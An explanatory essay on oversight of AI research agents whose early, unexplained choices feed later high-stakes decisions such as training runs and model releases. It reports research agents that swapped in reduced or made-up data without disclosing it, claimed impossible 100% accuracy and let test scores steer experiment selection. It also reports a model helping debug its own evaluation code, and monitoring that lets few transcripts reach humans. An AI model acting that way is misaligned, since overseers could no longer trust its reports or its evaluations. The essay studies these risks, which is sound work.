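# When high-stakes research decisions rest on unexplained groundwork done by AI

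## What is the problem, and where does it already arise?

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that let it write and run code, start experiments on a computing cluster, read the results and choose what to try next. AI laboratories now use these agents in machine-learning research, including research on the next generation of AI models. One project can involve hundreds of small choices, and the agent makes most of them without consulting anyone. Some of these choices later become part of the basis for a decision that is expensive or hard to undo, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model.

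The *groundwork* of a research decision is the early, low-effort choices and findings it depends on. A *decision point* is when a laboratory makes an expensive or hard-to-reverse commitment. Most people would want reasons at a decision point, and a good memo can supply them. It is much less clear what people should ask about the groundwork, which nobody explained at the time.

### How a research agent works

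The work runs in a loop. A person sets a goal, such as finding a training method that makes a model better at mathematics without extra computing. The agent reads the existing code, changes something, trains a small model for an hour and compares its score with that of an unchanged model. It then keeps or drops the change and tries another. Every round involves choices the person never specified: how big the small model should be, how many times to repeat a run, which test questions to use, and whether a strange number is a discovery or a bug. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in its economic research on coding sessions that people typically make most of the planning decisions (what to do) while Claude makes most of the execution decisions (how to do it). Groundwork consists mostly of execution decisions. Leaving these to the AI is more worrying in research than in ordinary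 programming, because the choice of test questions can determine which method wins.

*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem where a weaker AI model has to train a stronger one. Methods are usually scored by the share of a performance gap they recover. If the weak model scores *w*, the strong model scores *s* after learning from correct answers, and the same strong model scores *x* after learning from the weak one, the share is (*x* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*). Human researchers reached 23% in seven days. The nine copies reached 97% in five days, over 800 cumulative hours of research and at a computing cost of $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The 97% measures only the method they ended up with, so readers can't tell from it which of the things the copies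 tried in those 800 hours mattered, or why they gave up on the rest.

### Good judgement without reasons

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make whatever led to high scores more likely. *Glimpses of AI Progress*, a 2025 essay from Pathways AI, says that rewarding correct final answers is enough to teach a model to generate hypotheses, check its work and correct its errors. Sholto Douglas, who works on the method at Anthropic, told Patel in a 2025 interview, *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, that it can produce expert human performance "given the right feedback loop". He thought this had really been demonstrated only in competitive programming and mathematics at that time.

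Research is harder to score than a mathematics problem, but a laboratory can score it by checking, for example, whether a new training recipe lowers a larger model's error rate or whether a finding holds up when the experiment is repeated. An AI that learns from how its research turned out is an *outcome-trained researcher*. Its reward depends only on the result, so if the experiment works, a hunch that the model could never put into words is rewarded as much as a sound argument. Over many thousands of attempts, training reinforces the reliable hunches and filters out the lucky guesses. This could produce a researcher with excellent judgment that it can't explain, much as a chess master can see the right move well before she can say why it is right.

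The model can still give reasons when asked, and current models write out long chains of reasoning as they work. But training on outcomes rewards that reasoning only insofar as it helps with the result, so the text may not truthfully describe what drove the choice.

Some evidence suggests that models' research judgement is improving. A gentic.news summary of Anthropic's figures describes a comparison in which a model and a human researcher each picked the next step in a research session. The best model's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025, roughly even with the human, and 64% in April 2026. According to the same summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends. Any advantage the models have is therefore in the small steps that produce groundwork. But even a precise win rate would not explain why a model preferred any of those steps.

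### The decision-only rule

Suppose a laboratory responds by letting the agent explore freely and requiring it to justify itself only at decision points. This *decision-only rule* has many advantages.

Most of what an agent tries fails, but the failures cost little. A bad small run wastes a few dollars, and the agent can then delete it and return to the previous version of the code. When the research costs $22.50 an hour, ten minutes of a senior scientist's time spent on the reasons for a run can easily cost more than the run did. Human research already works in a similar way. A supervisor asks a doctoral student about her paper without asking why she tried a smaller learning rate along the way.

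Laboratories are also running out of human attention. As Claude generates more code, human review of that code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall gain. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. A person reading one decision a minute would need about 8,300 working years to read a billion of them.

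People look at very little by comparison. A second monitoring system examines transcripts after the fact and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 of the most serious reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore see perhaps one transcript per one or two million. The monitoring is also meant to catch dangerous behaviour, so it would not flag an agent that picks a poor test set for a sensible-sounding reason.

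### Why the rule may be hollow

In an invented example, an agent spends six weeks looking for a better way to train a large model and logs 400 choices along the way. It then recommends a recipe (the data, the settings and the order of steps) for a large training run. Its memo cites 12 results, which depend on 60 of the earlier choices and on 4 tools that many of the experiments shared. The memo is clear and well argued, and the recommendation follows if the 12 results are right. Under the decision-only rule, the agent doesn't have to do anything more.

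A reviewer reads the memo and asks why she should believe result 7. The answer depends on how the agent chose the test questions, the number of repeats and when to stop in week two, and the rule exempted those choices. If she takes result 7 on trust, the justification stops there. If she insists on having the choices explained, the exemption is gone and the agent has to produce reasons that it never recorded. The objection is that, in either case, the rule achieves less than it was supposed to.

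A reasonable reply is that justifications stop somewhere in every field. An engineer who designs a bridge looks up the strength of steel in a table, and nobody thinks her design is unjustified because she didn't test the steel herself. But the table is backed by a history of independent tests, and thousands of other engineers have had the chance to notice an error, whereas Result 7 comes from one afternoon's run by the same agent that now recommends the recipe. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether anything can support the groundwork as those independent tests support the table.

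A reviewer who asks for the agent's "reasons" could be asking for three different things. Suppose that in week two the agent dropped a collection of scanned textbooks from the training data. An *explanation* is an account of why it actually made that choice, which might be that the scans resembled material that had led to bad scores in its own training. A *justification* consists of reasons and evidence that make the choice acceptable, whether or not they influenced the agent. For example, models trained with the textbooks did worse in all three runs. A *provenance record* is a log of what the agent ran, the data and code it used, and the results.

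An explanation, a justification and a provenance record can each exist without the others. The agent may have dropped the textbooks on a hunch and found the supporting runs afterwards, in which case the justification is sound but doesn't explain the choice. "The files were slow to load, so I left them out" could be a true explanation that justifies nothing. Software can write a complete provenance record automatically, and someone reading it might still not understand what the agent was trying to do. What a reviewer needs depends on what she is worried about. If she is worried about honest mistakes, a justification is enough, as long as she has a record to check it against. If she is worried that the agent is steering the project toward a hidden aim, she needs the explanation, because such an agent could find respectable evidence for each step it already wanted to take.

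### Four ways into a decision

Groundwork can influence a decision in several ways, and even a careful reader of the memo can see only some of them. The textbooks might appear in the memo as a cited result, or they might shape the recipe without being mentioned.

Groundwork most obviously affects a decision by serving as evidence for it. The recipe uses data mixture B because B beat mixture A on a small model (result 7). If the agent stopped the run with mixture A too early, the recipe rests on a flawed comparison. At least the reviewer can see result 7 and ask about it.

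Groundwork also determines what the agent goes on to pursue. In the first week the agent tried five optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, for an hour each, and carried the best two forward. The memo contains a careful comparison of those two but nothing about the one-hour trials, even though the trials determined which two were compared. The ranking of the five may be quite different for a small model after an hour than for a large model after a month. The trials are among the 340 choices outside the 60 that the cited results depend on, and most of those 340 probably don't matter.

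The agent also leaves some alternatives out altogether. Perhaps a promising data source failed to load and the agent moved on, or the agent never considered changing the order of the data. The recipe it recommends is then the best of those it tried, which may be much worse than the best available. A provenance record gives little help here, because software logs what an agent runs and so has no entry for an option the agent never considered.

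The last route is through *shared instruments*, which are datasets, metrics, graders or pieces of code that many results use, so that one flaw affects them all. The agent in the example has four: a set of test questions, a formula that merges several scores into one, an automated grader and the code that loads the data. Suppose the grader gives a little extra credit for long answers. Every comparison that relied on it is then biased toward longer answers. If twelve results agree but all used this grader, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve independent ones.

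### Four positions

A laboratory could keep the decision-only rule and *justify at the decision only*, on the view that nobody can reasonably demand more than a strong enough memo. The reviewer reads the memo, questions the 12 results as they stand, and approves or refuses the run. This arrangement takes the least work, but it works only if the results deserve the trust she puts in them.

At the other extreme, the laboratory could *explain everything* by having the agent give its reasons for all 400 choices as it made them. Nobody would then have to reconstruct those reasons at the end. But somebody would have to read them, most would concern dead ends, and an agent trained on outcomes might have no true reasons to give.

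A middle course is to *trace back only what the decision uses*. The reviewer follows the decision's support back to the earlier choices and findings it depends on, and asks for an account of those. In the example, that means asking about 60 choices and 4 shared instruments and leaving the other 340 choices alone. This may be a sensible compromise, but it can miss things that shaped the decision without supporting it, such as the one-hour optimiser trials.

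The laboratory could instead ignore the reasons and run a *fresh test*, which checks the final claim on data or conditions that played no part in the exploration. It might train two medium-sized models, one with the new recipe and one with the old, and score them on questions that the agent never touched. There is a serious argument that if the new recipe wins, how the agent arrived at it doesn't matter, and people who design experiments tend to find this persuasive. But a win over the old recipe is no evidence about the recipes that the agent left out, and the test would also have to avoid the generous grader.

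These positions differ on what the reviewer should see, so they also depend on what an agent puts in its reports. Auditors of research agents have begun to measure what those reports include.

### The model that helped to test itself

The problem arises in real decisions as well as invented memos. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the tests behind the release. In section 1.2.4.4, on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic reports that it used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. Evaluation infrastructure is the code that runs the tests and collects the scores. It is a shared instrument, and Anthropic used it to help decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

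Anthropic itself raises the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that is supposed to measure it. It does not believe the risk was significant in this case, because it thinks its current training practices are unlikely to produce models with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It warns that teams under pressure may in the future accept code changes they don't fully understand, and says it is monitoring the risk and developing countermeasures.

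The answer is reasonable, but it addresses only motive. A model with no hidden aims can still introduce a bug into the scoring code, and Anthropic does not estimate in that passage how often this happened or say who checked the fixes. The reasoning may also be circular. Anthropic does not specify there which tests used the repaired code. If they included the tests for misaligned goals, then the finding of no such goals rests partly on code that the model helped repair. The argument from training practices avoids this problem because it draws on more than the tests of this one model, but it is also vaguer.

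The rest of the card shows how much a technical choice can matter. One question before the release was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, a threshold that would trigger further safeguards. A model gets its tools and instructions through software called a scaffold. On one automated test of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Anthropic disclosed this and took it as a sign that well-equipped models might be close to the threshold. A reader who saw only the standard score would have had a different impression.

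Anthropic could have ruled the threshold out if the model's benchmark scores had been low enough, but by then the model had roughly reached the cutoff. The decision therefore relied on qualitative impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could take over such a job with current or near-future tools. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which covers the same model, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It thought that the survey in that report provided little evidence, partly because of its size and the way Anthropic framed it. METR could make that criticism because Anthropic had described the survey. The stated justification for a decision can therefore be weak even before anyone examines the groundwork behind it.

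Anthropic has since given Claude a reviewer's role too. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Developers' safety documents vary in what they require of such assessments, and they cover few decisions other than releases.

### How much of the research AI already leads

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which the company calls a prototype. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no human in the loop. According to Mint, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, while AI at AL4 "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task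 from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

For groundwork, the important step is from AL3 to AL4. At AL3, a person directs the model closely, so they are present for many of the small choices and can object to them. At AL4, the person gives a high-level prompt and sees the product, but the model does most of the work in between. The index measures work, but it doesn't show how many choices that work involved or whether anyone asked about them.

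The measurement is also unusual. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, and notes in its September post on the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today lists the use of AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties Anthropic acknowledges. If Claude tends to overstate or understate its part in projects, the 26% will be too high or too low. The rise from under 1% is harder to explain by a constant bias of that kind, but a change in how staff write about their work, or in the rating model, could explain some of it. The figure is best read as a sign of a steep increase whose exact size is uncertain.

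METR provides a limited outside check. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded after an 11-week investigation that human researchers remain in control of the process and that much of the speed-up comes from their use of models as research assistants. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. METR could examine the redacted evidence, but other readers have only its conclusions and a table of what is missing.

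Decisions already depend on evidence of this kind. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this threshold met on 10 November, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) reports that, in an earlier version of the same share-offering document, Anthropic wrote that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build the next frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process.

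## Can an early choice be low-stakes if a high-stakes decision later depends on it?

The decision-only rule works only if a laboratory can tell low-stakes choices from high-stakes ones, and the obvious way is to look at what each choice costs. In the invented example, dropping the scanned textbooks in week two cost a few dollars of computing, and the agent could have put them back the next morning.

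The choice's *direct cost* is the loss to the laboratory if the choice is wrong and nobody builds on it. In week six, the agent recommends a recipe without the textbooks. Suppose the large training run costs $50 million and the model comes out worse at mathematics because the textbooks are missing. The choice then has *inherited stakes*, which are the losses it can cause through later decisions that use its result. The agent's small runs and their scores haven't changed since week two, but the stakes have risen because the recommendation uses the result.

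The agent could hardly have known this in week two, when it had no list of the choices that the results cited in the memo would depend on. Only 60 of its 400 choices turned out to be among them.

### Christiano's definition

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much and only the system's average behaviour counts, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. He wanted to study how to choose a good training objective for an AI without also having to deal with sudden catastrophes. Software that sorts holiday photos would qualify. If it starts mislabelling them, users complain, the developers retrain it, and a few hundred bad labels do no lasting harm.

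In the formal version, the AI produces one output at each step *t*, for *T* steps. *U*(*t*, *y*) is the expected value of everything that follows if the AI outputs *y* at step *t* and is aligned (behaves as it should) at every later step. *ρ* is a limit on how much one output can change *U*, and *k* is the delay, in steps, before developers can train the AI on what happened. The goal is for the AI's total value to fall short of an aligned AI's by at most a constant times *ρk*√*T*. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 multiplies this maximum shortfall by only 10, so the average loss it allows per decision shrinks. Christiano notes that the guarantee is meaningful only if *ρk*, the total damage AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

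By this definition, *U* covers everything that follows from an output, including a $50 million run with the wrong data, so the price of the textbook runs hardly matters.

However, *U* also assumes good behaviour from then on. A careful agent might recheck the textbooks before recommending the recipe, and then the early mistake would do very little harm. An early choice can therefore be low-stakes even if a high-stakes decision depends on it, as long as somebody would catch the mistake in time. But the decision-only rule doesn't require anyone to check the early choice.

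An informal note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, considers a catastrophe that requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful in itself. If we assume that the AI behaves well after each step, the first 99 steps look harmless and only the last looks high-stakes. To judge that last step, a reviewer would need to know that the other 99 preconditions were already in place, so the case supports the decision-only rule less than it seems to. The reviewer in the example sees only 12 results and a recommendation.

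### Feedback that comes too late

Some exploration fits Christiano's definition well. If the agent sets a learning rate too high, the small model's errors rise sharply within minutes and the agent tries a lower one. A hundred mistakes like that might waste an afternoon.

Other mistakes show up only after the laboratory has committed to a decision. Data mixture B beat mixture A on a small model, but the laboratory won't know whether B is also better for a model a thousand times larger until it has trained that model. By then it has spent the money, though it can use the outcome to improve the agent's next recommendation. More feedback can even make things worse. The grader that favours long answers returns a score every hour, and each score makes the agent more confident in the same wrong direction.

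Christiano recognises that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. He therefore asks only that the AI do as well as an aligned one in expectation, even if it might do worse in some outcomes. He doesn't think this changes the basic picture, and he may be right for his purpose of isolating one part of the alignment problem. This weaker standard is less help to a laboratory about to start a large run, because the laboratory's expectations about the run come from the groundwork.

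He also warns that a situation can be very risky even if every decision in it is low-stakes. His example is a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people couldn't understand those steps, things could still gradually go badly wrong.

### How sure a researcher needs to be

Philosophers of science debated a similar problem in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't just establish the facts and leave it to others to decide what matters, as many philosophers then thought they should. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient,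 but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

In the invented example, the agent dropped the textbooks after three runs. Three runs are plenty for deciding what to try the next day but may be far too few to justify a $50 million commitment.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, so nobody can work out from it alone how bad a mistake would be. Accepting it once and for all must therefore be the wrong choice for either the physician or the vet.

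Jeffrey multiplies the value of each outcome by the degree of belief in it and adds the results. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that mixture B is better, which is four times its confidence that it isn't. In tomorrow's small run, being wrong would do about as much harm as being right would do good, so the sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, and the agent should go ahead with B. Suppose that in the large run being wrong would do ten times as much harm as being right would do good. On the same evidence, the sum is then 4 × 1 − 1 × 10 = −6, and the laboratory should hold off. If the agent's notes had given the 80% figure, the reviewer could have used it for both decisions, but "B is better" would have suited only the small run.

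Jeffrey rejects holding every result to the strictest standard that any later use could require, because that standard would be wrong for all the less demanding uses. An agent that tested all 400 choices as though $50 million depended on each would explore very little.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis is 80% probable has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 80%, and that accepting hypotheses takes value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to carry out, and looks nothing like ordinary science. Books on electrodynamics, for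 example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

Jeffrey seems right that being 80% confident is different from accepting a statement about one's confidence. But an agent that puts "80%" in a memo had to stop checking that number at some point, and when it should stop depends on how the number will be used. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's argument as he gave it but defends a stronger version, in which people who advise policymakers have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

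### Judgements buried in the evidence

Rudner and Jeffrey both concentrated on the end of an investigation, when a scientist announces a conclusion or a probability. A scientist who accepts or rejects a hypothesis risks being wrong, which is called *inductive risk*. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists run the same kind of risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

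Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists evaluated the same slides from the female rats in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reached a different tumour count each time. In 1990 a team of seven, working at the paper industry's request, couldn't agree on how to classify many of the abnormalities and decided by majority vote, and Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

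A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and the regulations may then be too weak, while one who calls them all malignant may burden industry unnecessarily. Douglas concludes that the pathologists have to consider which mistake would be worse. Hiding the dose from them wouldn't have solved this, because most of the borderline cases were in the two higher-dose groups, whose livers showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise.

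This is a serious problem for Jeffrey's division of labour. A probability based on the tumour counts already depends on how somebody handled the borderline cases. The official who receives it can weigh the consequences of a wrong regulation, but she can't reconsider judgements that nobody told her about. The reviewer of the agent's memo is in the same position if the automated grader has been settling borderline answers in one direction.

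The agent's situation differs from the dioxin case in how much it costs to collect more data. A single study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, so toxicologists couldn't easily reduce both kinds of error by using more animals. An agent can repeat a small run thirty times for very little money, which removes much of the random error but none of the grader's bias.

The other difference is that the pathologists who re-read the slides knew what regulators would use them for, whereas an agent in week two usually doesn't know how people will use its work. Douglas limits her claim to errors whose consequences scientists can foresee. She describes cases where the consequences are hard to foresee as a "gray area" that people would have to debate case by case. A lot of early exploration falls into this area, so her argument gives an agent little guidance in week two. By week six it's obvious what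 the result is for, and the argument applies in full.

### Choices that nobody can separate out

Even a reviewer who knows the stakes may be unable to work out how an old choice affected the result. Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg made this case about climate models, large computer simulations that scientists have built up over decades. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* reports their point that even the order in which modellers add processes matters. Once modellers have represented some processes in one way, certain ways of representing the next one may no longer work.

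Parker sets out the fuller argument that Winsberg later developed. Climate scientists calculate probabilities from the spread of predictions across today's models. That spread depends on past choices, and the evidence often didn't show which option was best. Winsberg thinks social values decided those choices, for example when modellers cared more about predicting surface temperature than about some other quantity.

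Jeffrey's defenders can reply that a climate scientist could allow for the past choices built into her models, just as a doctor gives less weight to a positive result from a test known for false alarms. But she would have to judge how every past choice affects the prediction, including choices that other people made years ago in fields she doesn't know, and Winsberg argues that nobody can do this.

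Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates the role of values. Modellers may add a process because they already have the code for it, because it's easy to add or because a leading group did so. This is a fair objection to a claim about values, but it does little to reassure a reviewer. If the agent left out the textbooks because the files were slow to load, the choice still changed the recipe, even though no social value influenced it and nobody had considered the stakes.

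An AI laboratory can test the effect of a single choice more easily than a climate scientist can, because the agent's project lasted only six weeks and the laboratory can rerun parts of it with that choice changed. Testing each of the 60 choices beneath the memo's results this way would take 60 comparisons. But choices can interact, as they do in climate models. Even if each choice had just one alternative, there would be about a billion billion combinations, and the laboratory could test only a tiny share of them.

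### Can the agent just state its uncertainty?

Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) gives these critics a practical answer. He grants that errors can enter anywhere in a chain of research, from the data to the choice of model, and that scientists would have to make arbitrary choices along the way if they had to give plain answers such as "dioxin is safe below this dose". But they can hedge their answers by reporting a range, repeating the analysis with several models, varying the level of statistical significance, or saying what follows if a certain assumption holds. The decision-maker then sees how much depends on each choice and applies her own view of the risks. Betz cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as an organisation that works this way.

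Hedging is less demanding than what Jeffrey asked of scientists, because they don't need to put a probability on everything. In the example, the agent might write that B beat A in all three runs, that the advantage halved when it used a grader that ignores length, and that it never tested either mixture on a larger model. This would be very useful to the reviewer, and the agent could write it without knowing in week two that $50 million would depend on the result. If all groundwork came with hedges like these, the decision-only rule would be much easier to defend.

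Betz's critics doubt that scientists can hedge so completely. Douglas, whom Betz quotes, objects that a statement of uncertainty may itself be inaccurate, and that deciding this doesn't matter is a moral judgement. Betz relies on hedged claims being weaker than plain ones, and so less likely to be wrong. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to him, argues that the critics' case still applies to the IPCC's work. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes the middle position that reporting uncertainty can keep values out where the choice of method makes the uncertainty estimates only slightly less certain, and where people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the reports. It concludes that climate science doesn't meet these conditions.

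An AI agent can hedge a choice only if it knows that it made one and that the alternative might have been better. For example, it can report results from two graders only if it suspected the first. Majszak (2025) argues that climate scientists settle some uncertain choices by tacit knowledge and intuition. A researcher who works this way may never notice some of the choices she made. An outcome-trained AI researcher could be an extreme case, because it may not recognise its own hunches as hunches. It might carefully hedge everything it recognised as uncertain in its memo but not mention the choice that decided the result.

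### Setting the stakes when someone uses the result

If a choice's stakes depend on how its result is used, a laboratory can't permanently label the choice low-stakes or high-stakes when the agent makes it. The laboratory can accept each result as good enough for its present purpose and review it again when someone wants to use it for a bigger decision. Result 7 was good enough in week two to choose the next small run. When the agent cites it to support the large run, the reviewer can ask for ten repeats, a second grader and an account of how the agent picked the test questions.

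On this approach, exploratory choices are exempt from explanation until something later depends on them, so the agent doesn't have to stop and explain itself in week two. But it does have to keep enough of a record for someone to examine result 7 a month later, so it can't delete old runs just to tidy up.

The laboratory shouldn't always wait, though. Anyone who has run experiments can predict on the first day that nearly every later result will depend on the grader and the test questions. Checking the grader for an hour at the start could save the laboratory from redoing all 12 results in week six.

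The harder cases are choices like the one-hour optimiser trials, which the memo doesn't cite. No one will raise the standard for them in week six without knowing they took place, and the agent's report may be the only way to find out.

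## What do AI research agents leave out of their reports?

Leaving the one-hour optimiser trials out of the invented memo does no harm if the three rejected optimisers were worse, but it could do considerable harm if one of them was better. The reviewer needs to know how often agents leave choices out of their reports, and how often the missing choices would have changed the conclusion. Researchers have measured how often agents omit choices much better than how those omissions affect conclusions.

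### An invented task with traps

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a research task into a finished paper. It checks them for four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks (datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever metric makes their method look best, and running many experiments but reporting only those that happened to get good test scores.

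Language models have seen many public datasets during training, so a system could do well on a familiar one from memory. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because they made all the data themselves, Luo and colleagues could alter it and see how the systems responded.

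For the benchmark test, researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and gave them random five-letter names. They showed the systems a previous best score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, and asked them to select four datasets. Agent Laboratory made a selection in 945 of 1,000 runs, and 82.4% of those selections were the first four datasets on the list, even though the order changed from run to run. When the researchers removed the previous scores, the figure was still 79.6%. The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the scores, making 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see them, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

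A reader of the paper would assume there was a reason for using those four datasets, but the system just took the first four. Doing so isn't cheating, and it doesn't favour the system's own method.

To test for leaks, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers. They didn't catch either system doing this, but some runs scored above this limit for another reason. In one of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, the system used only part of the data and scored 71% where the limit was 70%. In another, it made up its own dataset, according to its logs as a way to work faster. Neither run's paper disclosed the change.

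The AI Scientist v2 used reduced or made-up data in five of its 20 runs. In three of these it reported 100% accuracy, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose what it had done. Luo and colleagues knew that 100% was impossible on the real data because they had corrupted the labels themselves, but without that disclosure an ordinary reader would have taken it for an excellent result.

The metric test gave a milder result, as the systems seem to have chosen scores arbitrarily rather than to make their results look better. They could use two equally reasonable scores, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. Luo and colleagues corrupted the labels so that results would look worse on one of the scores. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, including those where the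 colour score would have looked better. When the colour score came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it used a different measure instead of either score.

### Swapping the test scores

Researchers use validation data to choose between methods. They are supposed to use a separate set, the test data, only once, at the end. If a system tries 50 methods and reports the one with the highest test score, part of that score is luck and will probably disappear on new data.

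Both systems have an internal scoring step that picks which experiments to take forward. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects for each system, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. The swap would not affect a sound selection process. They ran the scoring step 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the swapped ones.

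| System and test scores | Picked the candidate with the best training and validation results | Picked the candidate with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, swapped | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, swapped | 31.5% | 49.0% |

The swap changed both systems' choices a great deal, especially those of The AI Scientist v2, so test scores do influence which experiment the systems select. A reader couldn't detect this influence from a finished paper that presents only the winning experiment. The swap doesn't show how much test scores inflate the published results, though, because test and validation scores usually agree in real projects.

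Luo and colleagues didn't set the same traps for people, so we can't tell from their results whether agents are worse than human researchers. People also choose convenient benchmarks and *p-hack*, trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Luo and colleagues argue that the danger is greater with AI because a system can go through so many candidates so quickly. Both systems date from 2025, and the researchers ran The AI Scientist v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code. Current models are much stronger and may no longer behave in some of these ways.

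### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues also tested whether another AI model could detect the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. When the model saw only the finished paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74.0%. Accuracy improved most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80.0%, which makes sense because the code shows directly which data the system trained on.

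Some flaws were too rare in the real projects, so the researchers planted them by hand, editing the code and altering the logs to match. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, the auditor with full access missed about 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 projects in 100 had a flaw, an auditor with these error rates would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 sound ones.

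A better model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study used, would probably do better with the logs. It might gain much less from the paper alone, because it still couldn't find information that the paper leaves out. In the invented example, this is a good reason to give the reviewer the agent's provenance record along with the memo.

### One dataset, many sound answers

A report can also fully describe its analysis and still leave out how easily a different analysis could have reached a different conclusion. This happens with human researchers too. In a 2018 study, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players)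 to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

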